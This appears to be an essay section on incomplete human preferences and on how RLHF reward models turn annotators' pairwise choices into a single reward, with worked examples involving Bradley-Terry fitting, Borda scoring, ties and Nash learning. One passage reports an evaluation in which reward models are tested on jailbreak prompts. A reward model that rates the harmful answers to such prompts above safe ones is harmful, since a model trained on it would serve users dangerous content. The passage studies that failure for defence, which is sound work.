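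The format probably accounts for some of the difference from Cettolin and Riedl's second experiment. Their only random option was an even chance labelled "indifferent", whereas a scale from 0 to 10 offers nine mixtures and may lead people to answer in the middle. Still, Agranov and Ortoleva report that the ranges remain sizable when counting only rows where a student gave each option at least a 40 per cent chance.

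Students may randomise because they can't rank the options, or because they have a complete ranking that violates independence and places a mixture of the options above either one. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that these two explanations are hard to separate even in theory. If a student has a complete ranking of the second kind, her comparisons that stay the same however we mix both options with a third lottery form an incomplete preference. This preference leaves two options unranked whenever she likes a mixture of them better than either one. Whether she counts as undecided therefore depends on whether we treat all her choices as her preference or only the part that satisfies independence.

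### Asking people whether they can compare

The most direct test of incomplete preferences is to let people say that they can't rank two options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 online participants to compare gambles that paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day was a verb. For each of 50 pairs, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer that they didn't know how they ranked them. They also compared the same pairs without the option to say they didn't know.

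To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn from their rankings and choose between two other gambles on their behalf. It would ignore any pair they said they didn't know how to rank. Undecided participants therefore had a reason to say so, since a made-up ranking might mislead the algorithm.

Although 39 per cent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, that answer made up only about 3 per cent of comparisons. Those who used it did so 3.3 times on average. Nearly everyone ranked a gamble equal to itself, so people seem to distinguish ties from pairs they can't rank.

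These participants, unlike the students in Maastricht, seem to have been undecided mainly about their tastes. Among those who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 per cent used the "don't know" answer, but so did 36 per cent of those who were sure. One participant was certain that the chance was 40 per cent and still couldn't rank 14 pairs. The share who used the answer stayed the same when Nielsen and Rigotti ran the experiment with a known probability, but rose to 76 per cent when they made the gambles more complicated and ambiguous. Simple bets of a few dollars may therefore understate how often people are undecided about harder questions, such as what a town should build.

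Forcing participants to choose one option from each pair made them violate transitivity far more often. Pairs that they had called incomparable or equal explain about a third of these violations. Between the two rounds, 95 per cent of participants reversed at least one strict preference. Nielsen and Rigotti treat such reversals as indirect signs of incompleteness, which would make incomplete preferences almost universal.

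I don't think the 95 per cent figure supports that conclusion. Someone with a complete ranking who slips at random in 3 per cent of her answers has about a 95 per cent chance of contradicting herself at least once if she sees 50 pairs twice each. The pattern of reversals is better evidence. People tend to contradict themselves on the same pairs that others say they can't rank, so both measures seem to pick out pairs that are hard in some way.

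### Unsure or undecided

Carelessness does not explain the "don't know" answers well. Participants took longest over these answers, and tended to give them when the gambles had very different payoffs rather than when the gambles were so similar that a careless person might miss the difference.

It is harder to rule out that people have a ranking but are unsure what it is. Nielsen and Rigotti asked participants why they had used the answer. Three-quarters said that they "didn't know" which gamble they preferred, as someone unsure of their own ranking would, and 17 per cent said that they did not know how to compare the two. Participants gave these explanations after the fact, and few people choose their words with this distinction in mind. Still, the explanations are a reason not to treat every such answer as a real gap in someone's preferences.

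Repeated choices raise the same difficulty. A participant whose answers change may be learning what she likes, in which case her later answers are better evidence of her ranking than her earlier ones. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) observe that researchers often interpret such changes as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. Learning becomes a less plausible explanation if her answers keep changing.

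Real preferences may also be intransitive as well as incomplete. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds both in the same choice data. No utility set can represent cyclic preferences, and nobody has yet developed a theory that allows both incompleteness and intransitivity while keeping an independence axiom like the one behind utility sets. The aggregation theorems therefore don't cover people who choose this way.

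### What annotators can record

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare or score an AI system's responses, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. An annotator who has to pick one of two responses is in the same position as the town's residents.

Adding answer options helps only if they distinguish incomparability from indifference and weak preference. A single option for ties combines indifference with incomparability, and "slightly better" records a weak preference, which is different from having none. An annotator may skip an item because she can't compare the responses, but she may also be tired or find the subject upsetting. Numerical scores always imply a comparison, because any two numbers can be compared. An annotator who gives one response 60 and another 70 has ranked them, even if she couldn't have ranked them directly.

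Agreement between annotators doesn't show whether each has a stable view. Suppose 70 per cent of a large group always choose response A and the rest always choose B. Two annotators picked at random agree 58 per cent of the time. They would agree just as often if every annotator instead had a 70 per cent chance of choosing A each time. We can distinguish these groups only by asking the same people twice. People in the first group always repeat their answer, while those in the second repeat it 58 per cent of the time.

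### The same annotator on the same item

Researchers seldom have the data to do this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that annotators rarely rate the same output twice in the most widely used datasets. They argue that we should find out whether annotations express preferences before we debate how to aggregate them. They start from Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many respondents seem to have had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative.

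Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and from measurement artefacts, such as misread responses. Genuine preferences should stay fairly stable over time and when the wording changes.

Ghafouri and colleagues test this on two datasets that happen to contain repeated or similar items. PRISM covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries. In 683 cases, the same annotator scored two nearly identical exchanges with an AI system, and in 20 per cent of these cases the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rate how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning, 17 per cent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than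 30 points. In one pair, both prompts were requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and an annotator rated one of them 100 and the other 0.

They then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt and response were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model at first 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

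These proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are among annotations, because the 44 cases include only scores that had changed by at least 15 points. The classification also depends heavily on content. Ghafouri and colleagues count a changing score for a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people no basis for a preference. The same scores could come from someone who read the scale differently each time or didn't care about the task.

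None of the four categories is quite the same as incompleteness. If Ben had to score the theatre and the pool repeatedly, he might favour whichever consideration was on his mind that day, and his scores would look like constructed preferences. But his underlying preference could be stable, since he would rank the dump last every time and be unable to compare the other buildings. Discarding his answers as unreliable would throw away the ranking he does have. A planner could instead keep his consistent comparisons and mark the others as unresolved.

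Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that annotators were inattentive. They reply that the inconsistencies vary with wording and subject matter, and persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear questions consistently. This counts against the idea that a few careless workers produced the inconsistencies, but it doesn't rule out lapses of attention on dull items such as greetings.

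Ghafouri and colleagues also find that in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. However, the scale may produce part of this effect. An annotator who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so filtering for consistency may also favour annotators who give high harm ratings. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

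### Several acceptable answers

Annotators may also have clear views that a forced choice can't express. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants which of three AI responses to a prompt were acceptable. Participants could accept any number, including none, and had to give reasons. The final data cover 107 prompts on subjects such as language, religion and work, and three participants judged the responses to each prompt.

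For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three judges. Participants accepted more than one response 70 per cent of the time. Some questions have more than one reasonable answer. For example, one person asked about Malaysia's independence may think of 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another may think of 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Chua and colleagues argue that forced choice can make one answer look like a favourite in such cases, because the data will always contain a winner.

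The 79 per cent figure shows that participants were fairly easy to satisfy, but not that they agreed on a particular set of good answers. They accepted 65 per cent of all responses, and if each acceptance had been an independent random event with that probability, we would expect about 80 per cent of prompts to have several responses with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence of agreement. For instance, judges who accepted a response about speaking Malay in a private company said that it explained the tension between national identity and business practice. Chua and colleagues also found no sign that people who accepted more responses were less likely to agree with the majority. With only 20 participants, the study can establish that several answers may be acceptable, but not how often this happens in Malaysia or elsewhere.

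A participant who accepts two responses may prefer either one, be indifferent between them, or be unable to compare them. To find out which, we would also have to ask her to compare the responses. Participants could skip prompts that made them uncomfortable. Skipping may be another sign of indecision, but it is hidden in the study's results because Chua and colleagues removed every prompt without a full set of three judgements.

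### Lotteries over responses

Neither annotation study asked people to compare lotteries, and the laboratory experiments that did used small sums of money as prizes. We therefore know little about annotators' utility sets for AI responses, even where we know which responses they find hard to rank.

Comparisons between outcomes that are certain can't fill this gap. Suppose Ben says that he can't rank the theatre, the pool and the library, and that all three are better than the dump. He would say the same if the library were worth 2 on both v and w instead of 1. But an even chance of the theatre or the pool is worth 1.5, so he prefers that chance to the library if the library is worth 1, and prefers the library if it is worth 2.

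Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. An annotator could say whether she would rather use a system that always gives one response or a system that gives each of two others half the time. If she could answer some of these questions but not others, her answers would begin to show which utility functions belong in the set that represents her preferences.

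## Reward models as aggregators of annotator preferences

A reward model gives each response a single number, so it ranks every pair of responses even when the annotators' preferences are incomplete. Engineers usually treat the number as an estimate of something all annotators share. When annotators disagree or can't compare two responses, fitting the model also determines how their preferences are combined.

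### From comparisons to a policy

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure, which has three steps.

1. Annotators read a prompt and two responses, and choose one response.
2. A neural network learns a reward r for each response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that an annotator chooses y over z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal rewards imply an even chance, a gap of 1 implies 73 per cent and a gap of 2 implies 88 per cent. Engineers adjust the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. It can then score responses that nobody has compared.
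3. The language model generates responses, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to the version it started from.

A language model's policy is its probability of giving each response to a prompt. If training in the third step fully succeeds, the new probability of a response y is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr(y)), where a larger β means a weaker penalty.

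A policy is a lottery over responses, and the third step ranks policies by their expected reward. This is the setting of Harsanyi's theorem, with the reward as society's vNM utility function. If the theorem's conditions held, the reward would have to be a weighted sum of the annotators' utilities.

Annotators compare individual responses rather than whole policies. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) makes this point about human evaluation of text generators. Choosing between two generators amounts to choosing between two lotteries over possible outputs, and there are far too many outputs for an annotator to do this directly. Inferring her preference between generators from her comparisons of single texts always requires further assumptions.

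### Where the scale comes from

The Bradley-Terry model supplies such an assumption. It measures the gap between two responses by how consistently people choose one over the other. This measure can differ greatly from the gap in a vNM utility function, which reflects the risks a person would take to get one response instead of the other.

Suppose annotators compare a flawless medical answer with two flawed versions. One has an obvious typing error, and 99 per cent of annotators choose the flawless answer over it. The other recommends a wrong dose, which few annotators notice, so only 60 per cent choose the flawless answer. The fitted reward gaps are ln(99/1) ≈ 4.6 for the typing error and ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 for the wrong dose. A policy that always gives the wrong dose loses 0.41 in expected reward, while one that makes the typing error one time in ten loses 0.46. Training would favour the first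 policy, although every annotator who understood both would presumably prefer the second.

The two scales agree if each annotator's chance of choosing a response is a logistic function of the gap in her vNM utility, with the same amount of noise for every pair. Nobody can check this empirical assumption from pairwise choices alone. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) represents annotators' ability by a number that multiplies the gap in utility, so annotators with zero ability choose at random. The share of correct labels depends only on the product of this ability and the spread of utilities among responses. Careful annotators who see small differences in utility can therefore produce the same data as careless annotators who see large ones.

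As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the standard procedure also assumes that annotators have a preference to report in the first place.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Reward models don't usually take the annotator's identity as an input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the poorest 20 per cent of users and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80 per cent of comparisons favour the answer without it. The fitted reward is therefore 1.39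 lower with the information than without it, and training makes the chatbot leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when preferences depend on hidden context, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, which is each response's average chance of winning a comparison against another response. The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

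Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative of the data's likelihood with respect to each response's reward is zero. This implies that each response's average predicted chance of winning equals its average observed chance, which is its Borda score. The average predicted chance rises with the response's own reward, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

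If each annotator has a complete ranking and follows it without error, a response's Borda score is still a sum over people. Each person contributes the share of other responses that she ranks below it. This tends to give extreme likes and dislikes less weight than adding utilities would. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this hurts the students who need the grant, but also prevents a small group with extreme preferences from dominating. Borda scoring can also give annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences.

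Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order matches the order of average utilities if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. If this condition fails, the order can be wrong even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. No method of processing pooled comparisons can always avoid this error, because populations with different average utilities can produce the same data.

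An and Du (2026) conclude more generally that any loss function fitted to pooled judgements acts as an aggregation rule, whether or not its designers think of it as one. Halpern and colleagues (2026) note that many developers first replace the votes on each pair of responses with the majority's choice. This changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win.

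### A forced choice between incomparable responses

Suppose annotators can't compare response B with response A or with A+, a slightly improved version of A. When they have to choose between B and either version of A, they pick at random. They choose A+ over A 90 per cent of the time. The company collects the same number of comparisons for each pair.

We can find the fitted rewards by setting each response's predicted wins equal to its observed wins. Each response appears in two of the three pairs, so its predicted wins are the sum of its two chances of winning.

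| | Observed chances of winning | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 0.9 against A, 0.5 against B | 1.4 |
| B | 0.5 against A+, 0.5 against A | 1.0 |
| A | 0.1 against A+, 0.5 against B | 0.6 |

Only differences in reward matter, so we can set B's reward to 0. The sums for A+ and A lie equally far above and below B's, so their rewards are d and −d for some number d. The condition for A+ is then

σ(2d) + σ(d) = 1.4.

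With d = 0.5, the left side is 0.731 + 0.622 = 1.353, which is too low. With d = 0.6, the left side is 0.769 + 0.646 = 1.414, which is too high. The solution is d ≈ 0.576, which gives 0.760 + 0.640 = 1.400.

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| A over B | 50% | 36% |

The fitted reward ranks A+ above B and B above A, although annotators have neither preference. It also understates their one actual preference, for A+ over A.

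Training then magnifies the invented ranking of A+ above B. If the original language model gives the three responses equal probabilities and β is 1, the new probabilities are 53 per cent for A+, 30 per cent for B and 17 per cent for A. If β is 5, they are 94, 5 and 0.3 per cent. The model then rarely produces B, although B did not lose to either of the other responses more often than it beat it.

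The reward model's prediction for A+ over B depends on which data the company collects. If annotators compare A+ with A ten times as often as they compare the other pairs, the prediction rises from 64 to 73 per cent. If the company instead collects equal numbers of comparisons for each pair but adds a second copy of A, and annotators treat the two copies alike, the prediction is 71 per cent. Halpern and colleagues report a more general result by Ariel Procaccia and others, that near-copies can change the rewards of unrelated responses. Language models produce many near-copies. Giving less weight to responses that have many similar ones solves the problem, but somebody has to decide how to measure similarity.

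More data for the same pairs wouldn't help. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a test of whether any single reward can fit the pooled choices. For each pair, we convert the chance of winning into the gap in reward that would produce it, then add the gaps around a loop. If a single reward fits, the sum must be zero, because the loop ends where it began. From A+ to A to B and back to A+, the gaps are ln 9, 0 and 0, which add up to about 2.2, so no single reward fits. The majority preferences contain no cycle here, so pooled choices can fail the test even without the voting paradox.

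Dong and colleagues also find that this problem can get worse when a reward model distinguishes responses more finely. A model that can't distinguish A from A+ gives all three responses the same reward, so it correctly predicts the even splits with B but misses the improvement from A to A+. If the model instead gives A+ a higher reward than A, it can't predict even splits for both comparisons with B. In experiments on three human preference datasets, total error was often lowest for representations with an intermediate level of detail.

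### Which axioms a single reward violates

Suppose every annotator has the same utility set, which consists of v, w and their mixtures. On v, A is worth 3, A+ is worth 3.1 and B is worth 0. On w, A is worth 0, A+ is worth 0.1 and B is worth 3.

The fitted reward satisfies Pareto preference in this case because it is a sum of v and w with positive weights, about 5.66v + 5.86w − 17.57. Whenever all annotators find one lottery over the three responses at least as good as another, so does the company. By chance, the fit amounts to selecting one function from near the middle of the set.

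It violates Pareto*, since no annotator finds A+ at least as good as B. Any other single reward would violate Pareto* too. Giving A+ and B the same number would make the company indifferent between them, so it would find each at least as good as the other, which no annotator does.

The fit also violates IIA. If the company removes A from the data, A+ and B get equal rewards, because annotators split evenly between them. Adding A back puts A+ ahead, although nobody's view of A+ and B has changed. Danan and colleagues' theorem for many profiles implies that any rule that always returns a single reward must violate IIA or Pareto preference, unless it gives no weight to anyone who might be undecided.

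Pareto preference can fail as well. In the medical example, the reward was higher for the policy that everyone would like less. It can also fail for single responses. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Luise Ge and others about reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features, with the weights fitted to the comparisons. For any of the usual loss functions, there are cases where every annotator prefers one response but the fitted model gives the other a higher reward. The same weights have to fit all comparisons at once, so many comparisons of one kind can outweigh a unanimous comparison of another kind. This doesn't happen if each response can have its own reward, as the Borda theorem assumes.

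With one fixed weight per annotator, a multi-utilitarian reward would be the set of all weighted sums that take one function from each annotator's utility set. We can compare two responses, y and z, without listing these sums, even with thousands of annotators. For each annotator, we find the smallest advantage that y has over z on any function in her set (a negative number if some function favours z) and multiply it by her weight. The company finds y at least as good as z exactly when these products add up to zero or more.

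The smallest advantage of A+ over A is 0.1 for every annotator, so A+ is better than A. The smallest advantage of A+ over B is −2.9, and that of B over A+ is −3.1, so neither is better. Suppose instead that 60 annotators have this set and another 40 have single utility functions on which A+ is better than B by 5. With weights of 1, the smallest advantages of A+ over B add up to 40 × 5 − 60 × 2.9 = 26, so the company ranks A+ above B even though most annotators are undecided between them.

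A utilitarian aggregate of annotators' preferences requires each annotator's preferences between lotteries and a way to compare units of utility between people, which ordinary comparison data doesn't provide.

### Ties and "cannot compare" labels

The simplest change is to let annotators report a tie. Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model, from 1967 and 1970, give ties their own probability. In the model of Rao and Kupper, annotators declare a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. If d is the gap in reward between y and z, the probabilities are

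- y wins: σ(d − α)
- z wins: σ(−d − α)
- tie: whatever remains.

A larger α makes ties more common. Davidson's model instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. In both models, ties are most likely when the rewards are equal.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use the Rao-Kupper model to calculate the error that arises when annotators who see a tie are forced to choose and do so at random. The fitted reward then understates the strength of every preference. For instance, if responses with equal rewards would tie half the time, a true reward gap of 1 appears as 0.77. Liu and colleagues propose a correction for existing data without ties. They tested explicit tie labels only on data labelled by language models, because they found few human datasets that include ties.

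Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested both tie models in a method that trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. For translation, they counted two translations as tied if they had nearly the same score on an automatic measure of quality. Adding these pairs to the standard method, with one translation labelled the winner, made the translations worse. Adding them with the tie models did not, and the trained model stayed closer to the original model. They found the same pattern for summaries.

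They also tested whether the trained models could recognise ties in new pairs of translations. A model trained by the standard method on clear preferences recognised 87 per cent of clear preferences but only 33 per cent of ties. A model trained with the Rao-Kupper formula recognised about 75 per cent of clear preferences and about 72 per cent of ties. The standard model also tended to favour one of two tied translations with near certainty.

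These are good results for indifference. But Chen and colleagues built their ties from translations of almost equal quality, so the results don't show what happens when annotators tick "tie" because they can't compare two responses. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) mentions ties and abstentions together, as if they were the same answer. In the example, suppose annotators mark every comparison with B as a tie and still choose A+ over A 90 per cent of the time. The Rao-Kupper model, with the same threshold as Chen and colleagues use, then predicts that annotators will choose A+ over B 41 per cent of the time, choose B over A+ 14 per cent of the time and declare a tie otherwise. The model still predicts a preference for A+ over B that annotators never expressed, because it treats ties as evidence of equal rewards, and A and A+ can't both have the same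 reward as B if A+ has a higher reward than A.

A separate label for "cannot compare" avoids this confusion. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives the expert four possible answers, including incomparability, and learns a reward with several components. Suppose there are two components, and A has the reward (3, 0), A+ has (3.1, 0.1) and B has (0, 3). A+ is then better than A on both components, while B is better than either of them only on the second. A utility set with two corners has the same structure, but the size of each reward component still depends on how people choose, not on how they rank lotteries.

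The label also removes the need to guess what undecided people do when they have to choose. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) considers two possibilities, that they reconsider until they reach a definite answer or that they pick at random. Suppose an annotator chooses one response 30 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent of the time, and is otherwise undecided. If she has to choose, she will pick the first response 75 per cent of the time if she reconsiders, which implies a gap of 1.1, and 60 per cent of the time if she picks at random, which implies a gap of 0.41.

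### Distributions, ensembles and separate rewards

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that standard reward models favoured one response about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. To detect hidden context, meaning information that affects annotators' judgments but isn't available to the model, Siththaranjan and colleagues had already used reward models that give each response a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single number. They tested this on data from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of the response pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, and the hidden context was which standard they had used.

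The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model fails if it scores the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions in the table score each response by a value near the bottom of its distribution instead of the average.

| Reward model | Failures on jailbreaks | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 25.1% | 68.2% |
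| Normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distribution over fixed values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution over fixed values, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that learned a distribution but used its average did worse than the version that learned a single number, so the gain came from the cautious rule, which is close to maximin.

Like a utility interval, a separate distribution for each response leaves out how the values of different responses vary together. A normal distribution for each response can match the choices between A, A+ and B as closely as we like if B's distribution is wide enough. But suppose we add B+, which annotators choose over B 90 per cent of the time and can't compare with A or A+. No set of normal distributions can then match all the choices, because the even splits require all four averages to be about the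 same, relative to the widest distribution, while the two improvements require at least two of them to differ clearly on that scale.

An ensemble of complete reward functions can reproduce these data. Suppose 45 per cent of the functions rank the options A+ > A > B, 45 per cent rank them B > A+ > A, 5 per cent rank them A > A+ > B, and 5 per cent rank them B > A > A+. If we draw a function at random for each comparison, A+ beats A 90 per cent of the time, and each beats B half the time. Halpern and colleagues describe earlier work by several of them that fits small ensembles so that the members' choices match the population's.

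The ensemble describes the choices accurately but doesn't explain them. We would get the same ensemble if half the annotators firmly preferred B and the other half firmly preferred A and A+. We also can't simply treat its members as a utility set, because one tenth of them rank A above A+, perhaps only as a result of annotators' mistakes. A rule that requires all members to agree would therefore lose the one clear preference in the data. A company would have to remove the mistakes first or accept less than full agreement, such as a majority, and majority preferences can form cycles.

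Another approach is to train a separate reward model for each group of annotators, or even for each user. The chatbot for students could then tell poorer students about the grant without bothering anyone else. Personal rewards need little data per user if each is a mixture of a few shared components. Separate rewards deal with disagreement between groups, but not with gaps in one person's preferences. If everyone in a group has the same utility set, the group's reward model will produce the same ranking of A+ above B, which is not in their preferences. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can reinforce what people already believe.

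A company can also use Nash learning from human feedback, which needs no reward, to find a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the example, the qualifying policies are A+, B and any mixture of the two. These are the unbeaten lotteries, all of which maximality would permit, and the method does not rank A+ against B. Adding a penalty for departing from the original language model still selects one mixture. If that model gives all three responses equal probabilities, the result approaches an even mixture of A+ and B as the penalty shrinks. Under the fitted reward, the probability of A+ would instead approach 1.

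Nash learning also has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility for a method that uses a single anonymous comparison from each annotator. Suppose annotators' utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with her utility gaps multiplied by a number η. The guarantee limits the ratio of the highest average utility that any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy that the method selects. Halpern and colleagues report that, when η is large, this ratio is never much more than η/2 for Nash learning. No such method can guarantee a lower ratio. If the policy is instead chosen to maximize the fitted reward without a penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about η and may grow as fast as η². These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare is lost in practice.

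### The case for a single number

Training needs one objective. For each response the language model generates, the procedure has to determine whether to make it more likely and by how much, and a set of conflicting rewards doesn't settle this. A company with such a set would have to select one reward function, average them all or apply maximin, and each option has the problems described for the council. Nash learning doesn't assign a reward to each response, but it still optimises an objective and has to produce one mixture of A+ and B.

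The harm may also be small. A+ and B are both unbeaten, so a language model that always gives A+ never gives a response that annotators consider worse than another. Its responses are less varied, but that matters more for a poem than for a recipe. The invented ranking of B above A matters only when A+ isn't available. If annotators have definite rankings, and the noise is about the same for every response, a pooled reward is a reasonable estimate of the average reward. Halpern and colleagues note that single rewards have worked well on tasks where people mostly agree.

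These arguments support reducing the preferences to one number for training, but not during data collection, because forced choices destroy information that the company can't recover later. If the company records which pairs annotators couldn't compare, it can train on one reward and still check whether another reward that fits the definite preferences would have led to a very different policy.

Dropping the hard pairs is a poor alternative. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model, who discarded pairs with similar responses. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared 3,600 pairs of answers to legal questions by fixed rules and discarded the ties, which left only 1,220. In the example, dropping the comparisons with B would leave no data about B. The reward model would still score B, but only by generalising from other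 responses. Annotators' hesitation at least shows that neither A nor A+ is clearly better or worse than B.
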